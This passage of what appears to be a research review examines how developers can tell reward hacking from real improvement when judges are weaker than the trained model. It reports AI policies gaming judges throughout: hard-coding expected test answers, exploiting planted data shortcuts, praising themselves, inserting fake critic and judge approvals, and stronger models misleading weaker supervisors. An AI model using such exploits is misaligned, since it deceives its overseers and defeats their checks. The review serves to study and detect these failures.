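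The source of the gain is even clearer in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), where the student trains directly on a checker's verdicts and the weak teacher only adjusts the size of the student's updates. How good the student can become is therefore limited by its own capacity and the checker, not by the teacher's ability.

Software tests give less information than an answer key, because a failure shows that a program is wrong but a pass doesn't show that it is right. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares ways of training on such one-sided results. Gains from group relative policy optimisation on the original benchmark did not carry over to new coding benchmarks, but gains from methods that concentrated on the failed programs did. A test-based reward is therefore a plausible source of real improvement,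 but a rising pass rate could still reflect faults the tests miss.

The other explanation is elicitation, where training brings out an ability that the model already had. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model on just eight problems. By the time its training reward levelled off, its score on a standard maths test had risen by almost 30 points, and a run with 2,048 problems was doing no better at the same step. Eight problems can't teach much mathematics, so most of the ability must have come from pretraining. The model also solved a larger share of problems at least once in 16 attempts, so it had not only become more consistent on problems it could already solve.

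Qwen models also kept most of their gains in maths and science when the researchers replaced up to 70% of the correct answers with each model's own most common wrong answer. Llama models gained less from the eight problems and did worse once half of the answers were wrong. To test whether the models' earlier training explained the difference, Rahman and colleagues pretrained a Llama model further on mathematics, then fine-tuned it on worked reasoning. It could then also learn from a few problems or from mostly wrong answers.

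Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning can add beyond eliciting abilities a model already has. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites the finding that the model before this training, given enough attempts at each problem, solves as many problems as the trained one. This suggests that training mostly makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can also create new abilities, because a model that gets better at simple steps can combine them into solutions it could not produce before.

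Elicitation can explain how a policy becomes more accurate than even the judge that trains it. This happened in Kenton and colleagues' baseline, where the judge supplied all of the reward, although the improvement did not last. Rahman and colleagues saw something similar when they rewarded a general-purpose Qwen model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The model improved on science questions at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Once training has brought out what the policy already knew, exploiting errors in the reward may be the easiest way left to increase it.

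A judge can also recognise a good solution that it could not have written, so a policy may become a better problem-solver than its training judge. But this doesn't easily explain a gap between the training and held-out judges' scores, because a held-out judge of similar ability should recognise the same solutions. If the training judge is less capable than the held-out judge, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with GPT-4o-mini, it is even harder to see what the policy could have learned from the training judge that the held-out judge would miss. Debate between models is one attempt to give a weaker judge the information it lacks.

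A good source of information makes a real gain plausible but doesn't prove it. In the eight-problem experiment, the rewards came from correct answers, yet the Llama model quickly reached nearly full reward while often giving reasoning that didn't support its answers. Rahman and colleagues concluded that it had memorised many of the answers. A held-out judge would be right to mark such solutions down for their reasoning.

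### Errors in areas the supervisor doesn't know

A model that knows more than its supervisor can also make mistakes that the supervisor won't notice. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) had weak models teach stronger ones to prefer harmless answers. In some runs they added a conflicting goal, such as a reward for harmful choices or extra training on helpfulness. They then took the examples that a student got right without the conflicting goal but wrong with it, and counted how many fell in areas where the strong model was confident when trained on correct labels but the weak model was not.

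In the first set of experiments, this share was around 20% or more in every case and exceeded 50% in some. It grew as the gap in capability widened. Some of that growth is expected because a more capable student knows more that its teacher doesn't. But the share grew faster than the number of examples where only the student knew the answer, and the researchers concluded that stronger models are more prone to deceive weaker ones.

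The results don't require an intention to deceive. When a teacher is unsure, its labels are close to 50–50 and give the student only weak guidance, so a conflicting goal has more influence. Yang, Shen and colleagues found the same pattern when the student saw only which answer the teacher preferred, but those labels would also be less reliable in areas the teacher did not know. They also found that training on only the teacher's correct and confident labels did not help. This removed the labels where the teacher was unsure, leaving nothing there to oppose the conflicting goal. Having the weak model teach a mid-sized one, which then taught the strongest, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

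Weak judges are most likely to miss a real gain in areas where the policy has more knowledge than they do. Training is also least able to correct the policy's mistakes in those areas.

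## Which checks separate the two without a judge as capable as the model?

A developer can often tell reward hacking from a genuine gain without a judge that could do the policy's task. The most reliable checks test outputs against something other than a judge's opinion, such as a known answer or a test the policy has not seen. Other checks look for the exploit, which can be easier to recognise than good work. For example, a reader who couldn't solve a programming problem may still notice that a program contains a list of the expected answers. Researchers have mostly tried these checks on hacked runs, so there is less evidence about how they perform when a weak judge misses a genuine gain.

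### Hidden anchors

A hidden anchor is a task whose correct answer the developer knows but hides from every judge. The developer mixes anchors with tasks that have no answer key and excludes them from the reward. The judges score them like any other task, while a program compares the policy's final answers with the key. On the anchors, the developer therefore knows the three quantities that a judge's score combines: the policy's accuracy (q) and the rates at which each judge accepts correct answers (t) and wrong ones (f).

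In a hacked run, the training judge accepts more of the model's answers on the anchors while accuracy stays flat or falls. If the gain is real and the held-out judge is missing it, accuracy on the anchors rises and the held-out judge rejects many of the newly correct answers.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran this kind of audit on school maths problems. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each training problem and judged them itself without the answer key. Training then made it favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou had the model reply in a short format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers to 1,319 test problems, up from 72%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. In a control run with the answer key as the reward, accuracy rose by about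 3 points and the judge's scores did not inflate.

The acceptance identity limits how far a judge can overstate quality. Subtracting q from the acceptance rate a gives

a − q = (1 − q)·f − q·(1 − t)

Since f cannot exceed 1, the overstatement cannot exceed 1 − q. A judge can overstate quality by up to 80 points when the policy's accuracy is 20%, but by at most 16 when it is 84%. When Zhou let the same model reason at length, its accuracy started at 84% and the overstatement after training was 9 points. Easy anchors can hide a hack because the policy gets few of them wrong, which leaves little room for overstatement. The anchors should be about as hard for the policy as the tasks they stand in for.

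It is less clear whether results on anchors carry over to tasks that nobody can check. They may, because the policy and the judge are the same in both cases, so a judge that has started to accept wrong answers to anchors has probably become less reliable elsewhere. Zhou also found inflated scores in programming, using hidden tests as the check. Picking the program the judge ranked highest out of 16, without any training, widened the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate from 20 to 59 points.

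School maths and programming problems can serve as anchors because a program can check their answers, but they can miss changes on other kinds of task. A policy trained on medical questions might learn to pad its answers with loosely relevant facts, and maths anchors would not reveal this. They would also miss a real improvement in how the policy weighs conflicting studies. Bad results on anchors are therefore more informative than good ones. If the training judge increasingly accepts wrong answers to anchors, the developer has good reason to distrust the run, whereas good results are reassuring mostly about tasks similar to the anchors.

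Results from one run may not apply to another. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with a Gemma model, changing only the random seed, and the judge's scores became inflated in three of the five runs. A developer therefore needs to check the anchors in every run.

Small sets of anchors give imprecise results. With 300 anchors and accuracy near 50%, the difference in accuracy between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 4 percentage points if the results are independent. Using the same anchors at both checkpoints usually reduces this error and shows which problems the policy can newly solve or can no longer solve. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of models trained without answer keys that lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained only 0.7%, although their average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

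### Changing the style but not the content

A developer can also rewrite the policy's outputs in a different style without changing the content, then have the same judge score them again. The gain in reward should shrink if it came from style and survive if it came from content. The same method can test the held-out judge. If that judge fails correct solutions in the policy's new style but passes the same solutions rewritten in the old style, it was penalising the style.

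Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They used only these scores to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on competition maths. The average reward rose from 0.246 to 0.641, then dropped to 0.472 when they rephrased the policy's solutions. Rephrasing therefore removed 43% of the gain:

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) ≈ 0.43

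True accuracy stayed below 4%, so the other 57% was not a real gain. One reward model had encouraged elaborate but flawed reasoning, and another had encouraged very short solutions that avoided mistakes by leaving out the substance. A large drop in reward after rephrasing is good evidence of hacking, but because rephrasing fixes neither of these problems, reward that survives it is only weak evidence of real improvement.

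The developer also has to rewrite the current policy's outputs, not a fixed set of examples. Before any training, Tiwari and colleagues found that rephrasing solutions from an existing benchmark usually changed the reward by less than 0.1. This suggested that style had little effect on the reward, but a policy trained against the same reward models still learned styles that earned higher rewards.

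The Evaluator Stress Test, which Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) introduced in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, compares two kinds of change. For each output, a program makes five versions with a different layout but the same content, for example by turning bullet points into paragraphs. It makes five more that keep the layout but paraphrase the text or extract its key information. The test measures how much the judge's score drops on average for each kind, then calculates

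G = format drop / (format drop + content drop + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A high G means that the score depends mostly on layout, and the test flags the output if G exceeds a threshold chosen on examples that people have labelled.

The researchers applied a system built around this test to Llama models trained on tasks such as summarising and answering questions. According to human labels on 1,200 examples, 74.2% of the outputs it flagged were gaming, and it found 78.6% of all gaming cases. It wrongly flagged 6.2% of legitimate outputs, but this rose to 18.3% when the rewritten versions failed automatic checks that their meaning had stayed the same. When a model tried to evade detection, only 65.9% of flagged outputs were gaming.

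Part of this performance came from the system's other detectors, one of which tracks how closely the judge agrees with people. Removing the stress test lowered the system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.734 to 0.694. The human labels also served as the ground truth, so the figures don't show how the test performs when people can't tell which answer is better.

G can also be hard to interpret. In one of Akter and colleagues' examples, the format drop was 0.31 and the content drop was −0.12, meaning the score rose after the content changed. G is then about 1.6, although it is supposed to lie between 0 and 1. Looking at the two drops separately is safer.

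### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a check that uses no judge, for cases where the reward comes from a checklist. The policy sees the checklist and writes ten answers to each of 300 questions. The researchers then calculate how likely the same policy would have been to write those answers without seeing the checklist. If training has taught the policy to meet the checklist's requirements, removing the checklist should make little difference to how likely those answers are.

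For a question x, a checklist C and an answer o written with C in view, the gap is the average over all questions and answers of

ℓ(o | x) − ℓ(o | x, C)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability that the policy gives each token (a word or part of a word). If ℓ is −1.0 with the checklist and −1.4 without it, the gap is −0.4. The gap rises towards zero as the policy learns to meet the checklist unprompted. The negative of the gap estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between answering with the checklist and answering without it, adjusted for length.

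The gap should keep rising while a policy is genuinely getting better at meeting the checklist's requirements. If the training reward keeps rising after the gap levels off or starts to fall, the policy is probably gaining reward in some other way. In the four main runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. In both runs with the weak training judge, the gap and the panel's reward peaked partway through training, while the training judge's reward kept rising until the end or close to it. With the strong judge, the gap kept rising until the final checkpoint.

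The timing of the peaks is better evidence than the high correlations, because any two curves that rise early and then level off will correlate strongly. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, although 100 steps is more than a fifth of a medical run. Both measures peaked near the end of the strong-judge runs, so only the two weak-judge runs tested whether the gap could identify an earlier peak. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same pattern with policies of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters.

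The gap is a useful stopping signal when judges are weak because it takes little compute and compares the policy only with itself. But it measures whether the policy has learned the checklist, not whether the checklist describes good work. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving even though judges without the checklist preferred the original model. The gap could also level off because the policy has learned all it can from the checklist. A developer could reasonably stop training at that point, but should not conclude that the policy has started to hack.

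### Held-out tests and transcripts

In programming, a developer can hide some tests from the model. A program that solves the problem should pass the hidden tests too, but one that has memorised the visible answers should fail them. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, tried this on 154 hard programming problems. They gave three commercial coding agents a folder with the problem and some tests, which the agents could read and edit, and held back 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem.

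Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven were hacks, such as programs with hard-coded expected answers. Another three used heuristics that worked on many inputs but did not solve the general problem. The other four were honest attempts: three were too slow and one missed an unusual case. Each honest attempt failed only one held-out test, so the number of failures helps separate honest mistakes from hacks.

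Passing the held-out tests didn't guarantee a real solution either. Three heuristic solutions from Claude Code passed every test, because the visible and held-out tests came from the same incomplete set. Held-out tests can also be wrong in the same way as the visible ones. Nine of the problems had faulty tests, most of which accepted only one of several valid answers, so a correct program can fail them. The agents produced nine hacks on those problems, and three passed all the tests.

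Gabor and colleagues also had language models read the submitted programs. On 308 submissions from two of the agents, GPT-5 missed 2 of the 12 confirmed hacks and wrongly flagged about 1% of the rest. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found the same share of misses on its own more complex tasks, but more of the honest work was wrongly flagged (4.6%). The number of misses in *EvilGenie* could be higher, because people reviewed the solutions flagged by at least one method and only a sample of the others.

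Most of the hacks were blatant, which partly explains why GPT-5 recognised them so well. A program that reads the expected answers from a file looks suspicious even to someone who can't solve the problem. A heuristic that fails on rare inputs is harder to spot, because the reader has to understand the problem well enough to think of those inputs.

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI agents small machine-learning prediction tasks, each with a planted shortcut. In one task, the rows of data came from groups such as users or devices. Each group had its own offset, which an agent could not predict from the other data but could look up for groups it had already seen. The public test set included familiar groups, but a hidden test set had only new ones, so an agent that looked up the offsets would do well on the public test and badly on the hidden one.

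Language-model judges classified 57.1% of the runs as hacked. On the two tasks that required predicting a number, the median hacked run had an error 1.005 higher on the hidden test than on the public one, compared with 0.012 higher for the median honest run. However, about 70% of honest runs did at least slightly worse on the hidden test, so a small drop is weak evidence that an agent cheated.

The judges had seen the hidden scores before deciding which runs were hacked, so the large difference between the groups does not independently confirm their verdicts. They agreed less on a task where the labels were coin flips and no honest method could beat 50% except by luck. At the smallest size, the public test for this task had 20 rows, giving a standard error of 11 points. An agent that tries many methods and keeps the best can therefore score well above 50%, and its score will drop on new data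 even if it never copied an answer.

Agents often mentioned the shortcut in their transcripts but questioned it much less often. In the runs that both judges considered hacked, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always showed some awareness of the shortcut but questioned whether using it was valid in only 34.7% of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed awareness in 88.4% and questioned the shortcut in 1.1%, and it usually described the shortcut as a successful strategy. A developer who searched the transcripts for confessions would miss most of the hacks, and would find more by searching for descriptions of the method.

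Hidden tests worked well in *BAITBENCH* because Prasad and colleagues knew the shortcut and removed it from the hidden data. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut may hold out data that still contains it, as happened with the heuristics in *EvilGenie*. Ordinary overfitting also lowers held-out scores, so a developer still has to find out how the policy earned its visible score.

### Searching training outputs for exploits

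A hack that is hard to spot in one output can become obvious when outputs are compared across a training run. If self-praise is rare in answers at step 50 but appears in most high-scoring answers at step 500, the developer has a specific exploit to test. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI agent built to search for such changes.

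To create runs with a known exploit, they added a bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as a particular word, a blessing, self-praise or a certain layout. They also tracked the score without the bonus. Six of their eight runs became hacked, between steps 68 and 478. In the other two, the policy never exploited the bonus.

The search agent could see the prompts, outputs, total scores and checklists, but not the bonus or the score without it. It compared early and late outputs, guessed at an exploit, measured how often it occurred and narrowed down when it began. It found the hacking in all six hacked runs and dated its start to within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which looked at each step in isolation, missed three of the six.

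The agent's largest error in estimating when an exploit started was 82 steps. In that run, the policy learned the required layout so slowly that the researchers' own estimates of the start ranged from step 301 to step 443. General-purpose coding agents also noticed a problem in all six runs, but were less reliable about when it started. One placed the start of the layout exploit at step 121.

The exploits reduced actual performance, which a held-out judge did not always detect. Of the policies trained to follow instructions, the one that had learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on a strict test, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without a bonus. But the language-model judge on Arena-Hard scored the self-praising policy slightly higher (10.5 against 8.5).

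These results are encouraging, but the planted exploits were simple, and each run had only one. Gupta and Joshi cite another detector that did better when it compared ten transcripts at a time than when it read each one alone, but it still performed poorly on hacks that depended on meaning. The comparison of search methods also used only hacked runs, so it doesn't show how often the agent would wrongly flag an honest one.

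False alarms can occur because real improvement also changes a policy's style. A policy that learns to check its answers may write "let me verify this" more often, and those answers may score higher because the checking works. Wang and colleagues found that policies tended to exploit a bonus sooner when its feature was more common in good answers, so a correlation between a feature and good answers is not enough to distinguish hacking from improvement. A developer who finds a suspicious feature can add it to some outputs and remove it from others, keeping everything else the same, to see whether the score changes.

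### Sudden jumps in the curve

The shape of the learning curve can reveal a hack when a policy discovers an exploit and quickly starts using it everywhere. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, found an example by accident while comparing 16 training runs. One run trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on general-knowledge questions from the HotpotQA dataset. GPT-4o graded the answers and could see the correct answer to each question.

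The model made little progress for about 400 steps. Its judged accuracy then rose from about 30% to 95% within a few hundred steps. Judged accuracy on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions, rose from about 5% to 95%, although the model had never trained on it. GPT-4o was the judge in both cases, so the new questions did not test whether the model was exploiting the judge, and a developer might have mistaken the SimpleQA result for proof that the gain generalised.

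Su exposed the problem by checking whether each answer contained the correct answer's text or its important words. In a sample of 150 SimpleQA questions from the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the answers correct, but only 6.7% passed this check, compared with 8.0% before training. Scoring the same answers five times gave almost identical results, so the judge's mistakes were consistent. The post does not explain why judged accuracy in this sample was so far below the 95% on the curve.

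Text matching is crude because it misses correct answers that are worded differently and can match a wrong answer that mentions the right name. Before training, more answers matched the correct text than GPT-4o marked correct. Even so, 85% of the trained model's accepted answers lacked the correct text, compared with 12% before training, a rise far too large for a few paraphrases to explain. Where the answers are short, this check takes almost no compute and does not need a capable judge.

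The trained model had learned to write longer answers with headings, bullet points and sections labelled "Key context". When Su had GPT-4o add similar formatting to the untrained model's answers, their score on SimpleQA rose by 12 points, which confirmed that the judge gave higher scores for the style. However, rewriting both models' answers only reduced the trained model's false lead on SimpleQA, from 26 points to 24 when GPT-4o rewrote them and to 10 when GPT-5 did. As with Tiwari and colleagues' maths policy, changing the style revealed only part of the hack.

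Hacking does not always produce a jump. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the share of newly credited items that the panel rejected rose gradually over hundreds of steps. In Wang and colleagues' slow run, the layout exploit took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of high-scoring outputs. A genuine gain can also be sudden, as when a policy that already solves the problems learns to put its answer in the place the checker reads. So a jump is a good reason to read the outputs from before and after it, but a smooth curve is only weak evidence that the model isn't hacking.

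### Re-scoring with stronger judges

A developer whose judges are all weaker than the policy can still compare the judges with one another. A somewhat stronger judge should recognise more of the improvement if the policy has improved in ways the weakest judge can't follow, and should catch more of the mistakes if the policy is fooling its judges.

Suppose that three judges start with the same error rates and all give the 48% score from the earlier example. In one case, quality rises from 40% to 60%. The weakest judge now accepts 57% of good outputs, the next 75% and the strongest 90%, while each still accepts 20% of bad ones. Their scores are 42%, 53% and 62%. In the other case, quality falls from 40% to 13%, and each judge still accepts 90% of good outputs. If the judges now accept 35%, 28% and 20% of bad ones, their scores are 42%, 36% and 29%. The weakest judge's score falls to 42% in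 both cases, but the two stronger judges' scores rise in the first case and fall in the second.

This prediction is an inference, and the research discussed so far only partly tests it. In the hacking case, Zhou had several other judges score the school-maths answers from one of the self-judging runs. The acceptance rates in the next table follow from the error rates and accuracy that Zhou reports.

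| Judge | Accepted before training | Accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 72% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66% | 85% |
| Qwen3-14B | 65% | 80% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 58% |
| Answer key | 21% | 20% |

Among the Qwen judges, the rise shrank from 20 points to 15 as the judge grew, as expected with hacking. But a developer who trusted the largest one would have concluded that three quarters of the gain was real, when none of it was. The Llama judge was much closer to the truth despite being smaller, so changing the model family helped more than increasing the size. The Gemma judge, also from another family, still recorded a rise of 12 points.

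Combining judges did not solve the problem. When Zhou required the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all to agree, they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar mistakes that they were worth about two independent votes. If all the judges miss the same errors, a hack can look like a real gain to every judge, from the weakest to the strongest.

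Qwen3-4B accepted most of the wrong answers it was shown even though it could solve 93% of the problems itself, so lack of ability did not cause this blind spot. On a smaller set, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. Re-scoring with a stronger judge can therefore reveal more if that judge also works differently from the first.

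Having the judge write its own solution first depends on the judge being able to solve the problems. If the policy has surpassed the judge, the judge will often reject correct solutions because its own answer is wrong. In Zhou's programming experiment, writing a solution first helped the larger judges but slightly increased how much the smallest one overrated the programs it picked.

There is less evidence that re-scoring can identify genuine gains. The closest example is the audit of Omni-MATH, where a stronger judge raised one leading model's score on the hardest problems by 12 points. But the audit compared finished models and gave the judges reference answers, so it did not test whether re-scoring can identify a genuine gain during training.

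A developer who tries re-scoring should give every judge the same instructions. In the programming experiment, Llama and Mistral judges went from rejecting too many programs to accepting far too many when Zhou switched from strict to lenient instructions. The developer should also have each judge score both checkpoints, because a strict judge may give both low scores but still score the later one higher.

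### What each check predicts

The checks cover different weaknesses, so a developer can use one to follow up on another. For instance, a developer who finds a possible exploit by searching the training outputs can use restyling to test whether it affects the score and anchors to check whether accuracy has changed.

| Check | If the policy is hacking | If the gain is genuine but the held-out judge misses it | How the check can mislead |
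|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden anchors | Training judge accepts more answers, but accuracy is flat or falls | Accuracy rises, and the held-out judge fails many newly correct answers | Anchors may be easier than the other tasks or unlike them |
| Restyling outputs | Training reward drops | Training reward holds, and the held-out score may recover in the old style | Some exploits survive, and rewriting can damage good content |
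| Self-internalization gap | Levels off or falls while the reward keeps rising | Keeps rising towards zero | It cannot detect a bad checklist |
| Held-out tests | Policy passes visible tests but fails held-out ones | Policy passes both | Both sets may share a flaw, and honest work can fail a test |
| Reading code and transcripts | Outputs contain an explicit shortcut | Outputs contain a real attempt at the task | Subtle shortcuts can look legitimate |
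| Searching training outputs | A feature spreads and raises the score without improving the work | New features reflect better work | A harmless change of style can look like an exploit |
| Shape of the curve | Reward often jumps suddenly | Reward usually rises gradually | Either kind of run can produce either shape |
| Re-scoring with stronger judges | Stronger judges find less improvement or a larger decline | Stronger judges find more improvement | All the judges may share a blind spot |

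## Can a weaker judge be helped to recognise better work?

A stronger model can help a weaker judge recognise good work by explaining or criticising it. In one experiment, a short critique almost eliminated the judge's wrong rejections. But a model defending its own answer can make a judge accept wrong answers as well as right ones, and a critic rewarded for finding fault can persuade a judge to reject correct work. Training with a critic has reduced reward hacking in maths, but only after researchers limited how much the critic could write.

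### Explanations and critiques

A judge that can't solve a problem may still be able to check one step of a solution once another model points to it. For example, a judge that couldn't write a program may be able to confirm that the program fails on a particular input. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, a method that relies on this kind of checking. Models argue in front of a judge, and training rewards the model that convinces the judge.

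This kind of help improves a judge only if it raises t (the share of good outputs the judge accepts) by more than it raises f (the share of bad outputs it accepts). If an explanation raises both by 20 percentage points, the policy's score rises but the judge is no better at telling good work from bad.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured both kinds of error. A stronger model wrote an answer, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The judge saw the answer alone, with the stronger model's defence of it, or with a critique. The stronger model also wrote the critique, which could agree or disagree with the answer.

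In one pairing, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers and the older Opus 4.5 judged them. The tasks were 119 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Opus 4.6 solved 60.5% of them, while Opus 4.5 solved 28.8% when it tried them itself. The rates below are calculated from the study's counts.

| What the judge saw | Correct answers accepted (t) | Wrong answers accepted (f) | J = t − f |
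|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 65% | 40% | 0.25 |
| Answer and author's defence | 96% | 70% | 0.26 |
| Answer and critique | 99% | 49% | 0.50 |

With the answer alone, the judge rejected about a third of the correct solutions. The author's defence fixed most of those mistakes, but it persuaded the judge to accept wrong answers almost as often, so J barely changed. The critique fixed nearly all the wrong rejections and added far fewer wrong acceptances. There were only 47 wrong answers, so each value of f has a standard error of about 7 points.

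The critique made the score itself less accurate. Without the critique, the judge accepted 55% of answers, which was close to the true 60.5% because its two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. With it, the judge accepted 79%. However, a judge with a J of 0.50 would show a 20-point improvement as a 10-point rise, compared with 5 points for a judge with a J of 0.25. The critique would therefore help a developer compare checkpoints, as long as the error rates stayed the same.

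### Why some judges did not benefit

The critique helped in three of the five pairings. The next table gives each kind of error as a share of all verdicts, first for the answer alone and then with the critique.

| Author and critic | Judge | Task | Wrong rejections | Wrong acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 21.0% → 0.8% | 16.0% → 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 10.8% → 0% | 13.3% → 9.2% |
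| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 4.7% → 3.4% | 17.0% → 7.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Programming | 3.7% → 3.2% | 13.0% → 14.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 13.8% → 11.4% | 11.3% → 11.1% |

Elasky and colleagues propose that a critique helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. Both conditions held in the top three pairings and failed in the other two. Because there were only five pairings, the researchers treat this as a hypothesis.

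The gpt-oss judge checked less when it had a critique to read. In a review of its correct verdicts, it had done its own checking in 67% of cases when it saw only the answer and 16% when it also saw a critique. In a full debate about one faulty program, the critic correctly warned that the program failed when the input was 0, but misreported what it would print. The judge wrote in a table that the code had a special rule for 0, which it did not, and passed the program with 99% confidence.

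Even the judges that benefited may have been copying the critic's verdict. In the three successful pairings, the judge ended up about as accurate as the critic. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that the stronger Qwen judge's recall (normally the share of correct answers it accepts) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics are more likely to be wrong on hard questions, which accounts for some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues think the judge was probably accepting the critic's verdict without checking it. If so, adding a critic mostly replaces the judge's errors with the critic's.

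Their additional maths experiments also show why debate should be compared with showing the judge the answer alone. They scored each judge by macro-F1, which averages its performance on correct and wrong answers. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 when it saw the answer alone, 0.682 after hearing only the author's defence, and 0.746 after a full debate. The full debate undid the harm from the author's defence but did not improve on the answer alone.

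A more capable judge benefits less from a critique. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the same 122-billion-parameter model that wrote the critiques, the critique's benefit fell from 18.5 points of macro-F1 to 4.6, because the judge's accuracy without a critique rose while its accuracy with one hardly changed. Rebuttals after the opening critique made no measurable difference in any pairing where the critique helped.

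Earlier debate experiments gave mixed results, partly because they tested different kinds of weakness. Several used questions about a passage that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Debate had less of an advantage when the judge could also read the passage, so some of the benefit came from giving the judge facts it lacked. A judge assessing a more capable policy can usually see the whole output but may not be able to follow it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first increase in judge accuracy from training models to debate, after an earlier attempt found no significant increase.

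### Training with a critic

In the experiments on fixed answers, neither the author nor the critic could learn what persuaded the judge. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind let both learn. Their policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept unchanged. The policy soon became better than the judge at solving the maths problems.

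The experiment compared three ways of rewarding the policy. In one, the judge read the solution alone. In another, the judge also read a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words. In the third, an answer key supplied the reward. The same model played both author and critic, with different instructions for each role. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solution, the author received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25, before any penalties for breaking the format or word limit.

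| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems | What happened after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The critic recovered about 45% of the performance gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key:

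(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The two-point gain is small, and the more useful result is that accuracy stayed at its peak. A developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays at its peak is safer than one that must be stopped at the right moment.

Without a critic, the policy learned to write fake comments approving its own solutions. In one problem, a secretary receives nine numbered letters in order during the day and types from the top of the pile whenever there is time. Letter 8 is typed before lunch, and the problem asks how many orders are possible for typing the rest after lunch. The policy answered 128, wrongly assuming that letter 9 always arrives before the secretary types any of the other remaining letters. It then added comments in the voices of the critic and the judge, including "Very easy to follow. Correct. Easy win." The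 judge repeated the flawed argument and accepted the answer. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of solutions contained fake comments like these. The judge's replies also shrank during training, from about 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, the policy still took shortcuts but didn't develop these tricks. In one solution, it found the minimum of an expression at a value its variables could never reach. The critic pointed this out in under 100 words. The judge checked the objection and failed the solution.

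The comparison is weakened by uneven numbers of runs, with three using the judge alone, four using a critic and only one using the answer key. The runs with a critic also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions. Slower learning could itself delay hacking. However, by about 40% of the way through the run, newer versions of the author and critic no longer reliably beat slightly older ones, which suggests that training had mostly settled.

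### Which errors changed?

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient. This is the ordinary correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth when a pass and a correct solution each count as 1, and a fail and a wrong solution each count as 0. A judge that is always right scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. In terms of the policy's accuracy q and the acceptance rate a, the coefficient is

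(t − f) · √[q(1 − q) / (a(1 − a))]

Suppose half of all solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Its coefficient is 0.80. The coefficient drops to 0.52 if the judge starts accepting 40% of wrong solutions, or if it instead starts accepting only 60% of correct ones. A falling coefficient therefore shows that the judge is getting worse, but not whether it is accepting more wrong solutions or rejecting more correct ones.

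In the runs without a critic, the reward rose while both accuracy and the coefficient fell, which can only happen if the judge accepted more of the wrong solutions. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, which is good evidence that a critic can slow hacking. But the paper doesn't report wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, so it doesn't show whether the critic helped the judge recognise good work it would otherwise have rejected.

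### Critics that make judges reject good work

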